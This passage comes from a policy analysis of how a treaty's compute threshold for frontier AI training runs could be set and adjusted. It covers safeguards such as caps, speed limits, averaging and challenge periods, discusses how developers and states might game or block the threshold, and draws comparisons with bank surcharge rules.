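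The notifications under paragraph 8 would reveal the practice, because they give the secretariat the start date and size of every run above 10^25 FLOP. Start dates that cluster just after a new threshold takes effect are a warning sign, as are sizes that cluster just below the threshold. The Federal Reserve has seen bank scores cluster near the top of each surcharge band, and it proposes to replace the 100-point bands with 20-point bands so that crossing a boundary raises the surcharge by less. A treaty could similarly add duties in steps as runs get larger, for instance by requiring a short risk report at T and full outside testing at 3T.

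If timing still causes trouble, the secretariat can average M over the last four quarters. A training run that suddenly raises M tenfold would then raise the average only 3.25-fold in its first quarter. When M grows 4.5-fold a year, the average is about 62% of the current M, so the parties would need a k of about 6 to get the same line.

### Moving in and out of coverage

Suppose a company trains a model of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start and triples its run each year, while the frontier grows 4.5-fold. If the clause has only a cap, the company has testing duties at the start. After a year its model is 4.2 × 10^26 and the line is 4.5 × 10^26, so the duties lapse. After two years its model is almost 1.3 × 10^27 and the cap has stopped the line at 5 × 10^26, so the duties return. The company might dismiss its safety testers and then have to find new ones a year later. With the speed limit, the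 line is only 2 × 10^26 after one year, and the company stays covered.

This is easy to spot in lists of covered developers, where the same names disappear and return. A simple fix is to keep a developer's organisational duties, such as having a testing team and an incident plan, in force for a year after its last covered model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act similarly smooths its financial tests by applying them on the first day of each month to a developer's revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, so one weak quarter has little effect.

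### Disputes over the published figure

The safeguards make many disputes over M pointless. A year into the growth scenario, M is 4.5 × 10^27 and M / k is 4.5 × 10^26, but the speed limit keeps the threshold at 2 × 10^26. The secretariat's figure for M could be too low by more than half, or too high by any amount, without changing the threshold. By the end of the second year, the figure could be too low by a factor of five.

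The figure matters again in a plateau, because any disagreement about the largest run becomes a disagreement about the line. Parties that agree about the hardware may still disagree about what to count. Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small model should include that of a larger model that generated its data. Suppose a state's leading company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on text from a model that took 10^27 FLOP. A state that wants a higher line could claim 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for the new model and raise M by a fifth, although nobody has trained anything larger than before. The treaty therefore needs counting rules in its annex before the first calculation, and the rule recommended earlier would exclude the larger model's training.

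A challenge can suspend a rise in the threshold for at most 60 days from the date of the challenge. Paragraph 4 measures the next step from the previously calculated threshold, whether or not it has taken effect, so a party that objects every quarter can delay each rise but can't slow the long-term climb. If a party's challenges all push the threshold in the same direction and the panel rejects them, the other parties will know that it is trying to move the threshold that way.

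### Parties that prefer the automatic result

The hardest problem arises when the fallback already gives one party what it wants, so that party has no reason to negotiate. Suppose state P hosts companies that train models of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants them exempt, while state Q wants to keep the line at 10^26. If the old number stays in force until both agree, Q can refuse to move, and P has to offer something in return for a higher line. If M / k takes over instead, with no safeguards, P can wait a year for a line of 4.5 × 10^26 and will accept nothing lower unless Q offers something in return.

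Any default favours someone, so the choice of fallback is a large part of the bargain. The safeguards limit how much P gains by waiting. With the speed limit, a year's delay gets P a testing line of 2 × 10^26. With the cap, the line can never exceed 5 × 10^26 without Q's consent. Paragraph 8 gives P another reason to negotiate, because its companies must keep protecting their models against theft and misuse down to the last agreed number, however high the testing line goes. Q also has a reason to negotiate, since the testing line still rises until it agrees to a new number.

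A party in P's position will rarely admit to blocking. Signs of blocking are that it rejects every number without proposing one, and that its companies have planned runs between the current threshold and the next few automatic steps. The secretariat can see those plans if developers have to notify it before training starts. The treaty could also require each party to submit a number, with reasons, three months before the deadline. That wouldn't force anyone to compromise, but a state that proposed nothing, or a number far above what its own safety institute recommends, would have to explain why.

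States will also bargain over the formula itself. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, accepts the principle of adjusting the fixed coefficients for growth but wants the adjustment to start from the end of 2012. By its figures, the economy has grown 91% in nominal terms since then, so the coefficients would fall by far more than under the Federal Reserve's factor of 1.2. In a treaty, states would have similar arguments about k, the cap, the floor, the speed limit and the starting number for the first calculation. Having to agree on five numbers instead of one weakens the claim that a formula saves negotiation. It would save negotiation only later, and only if the parties settle all five numbers before they know which of their companies will be just above the line.
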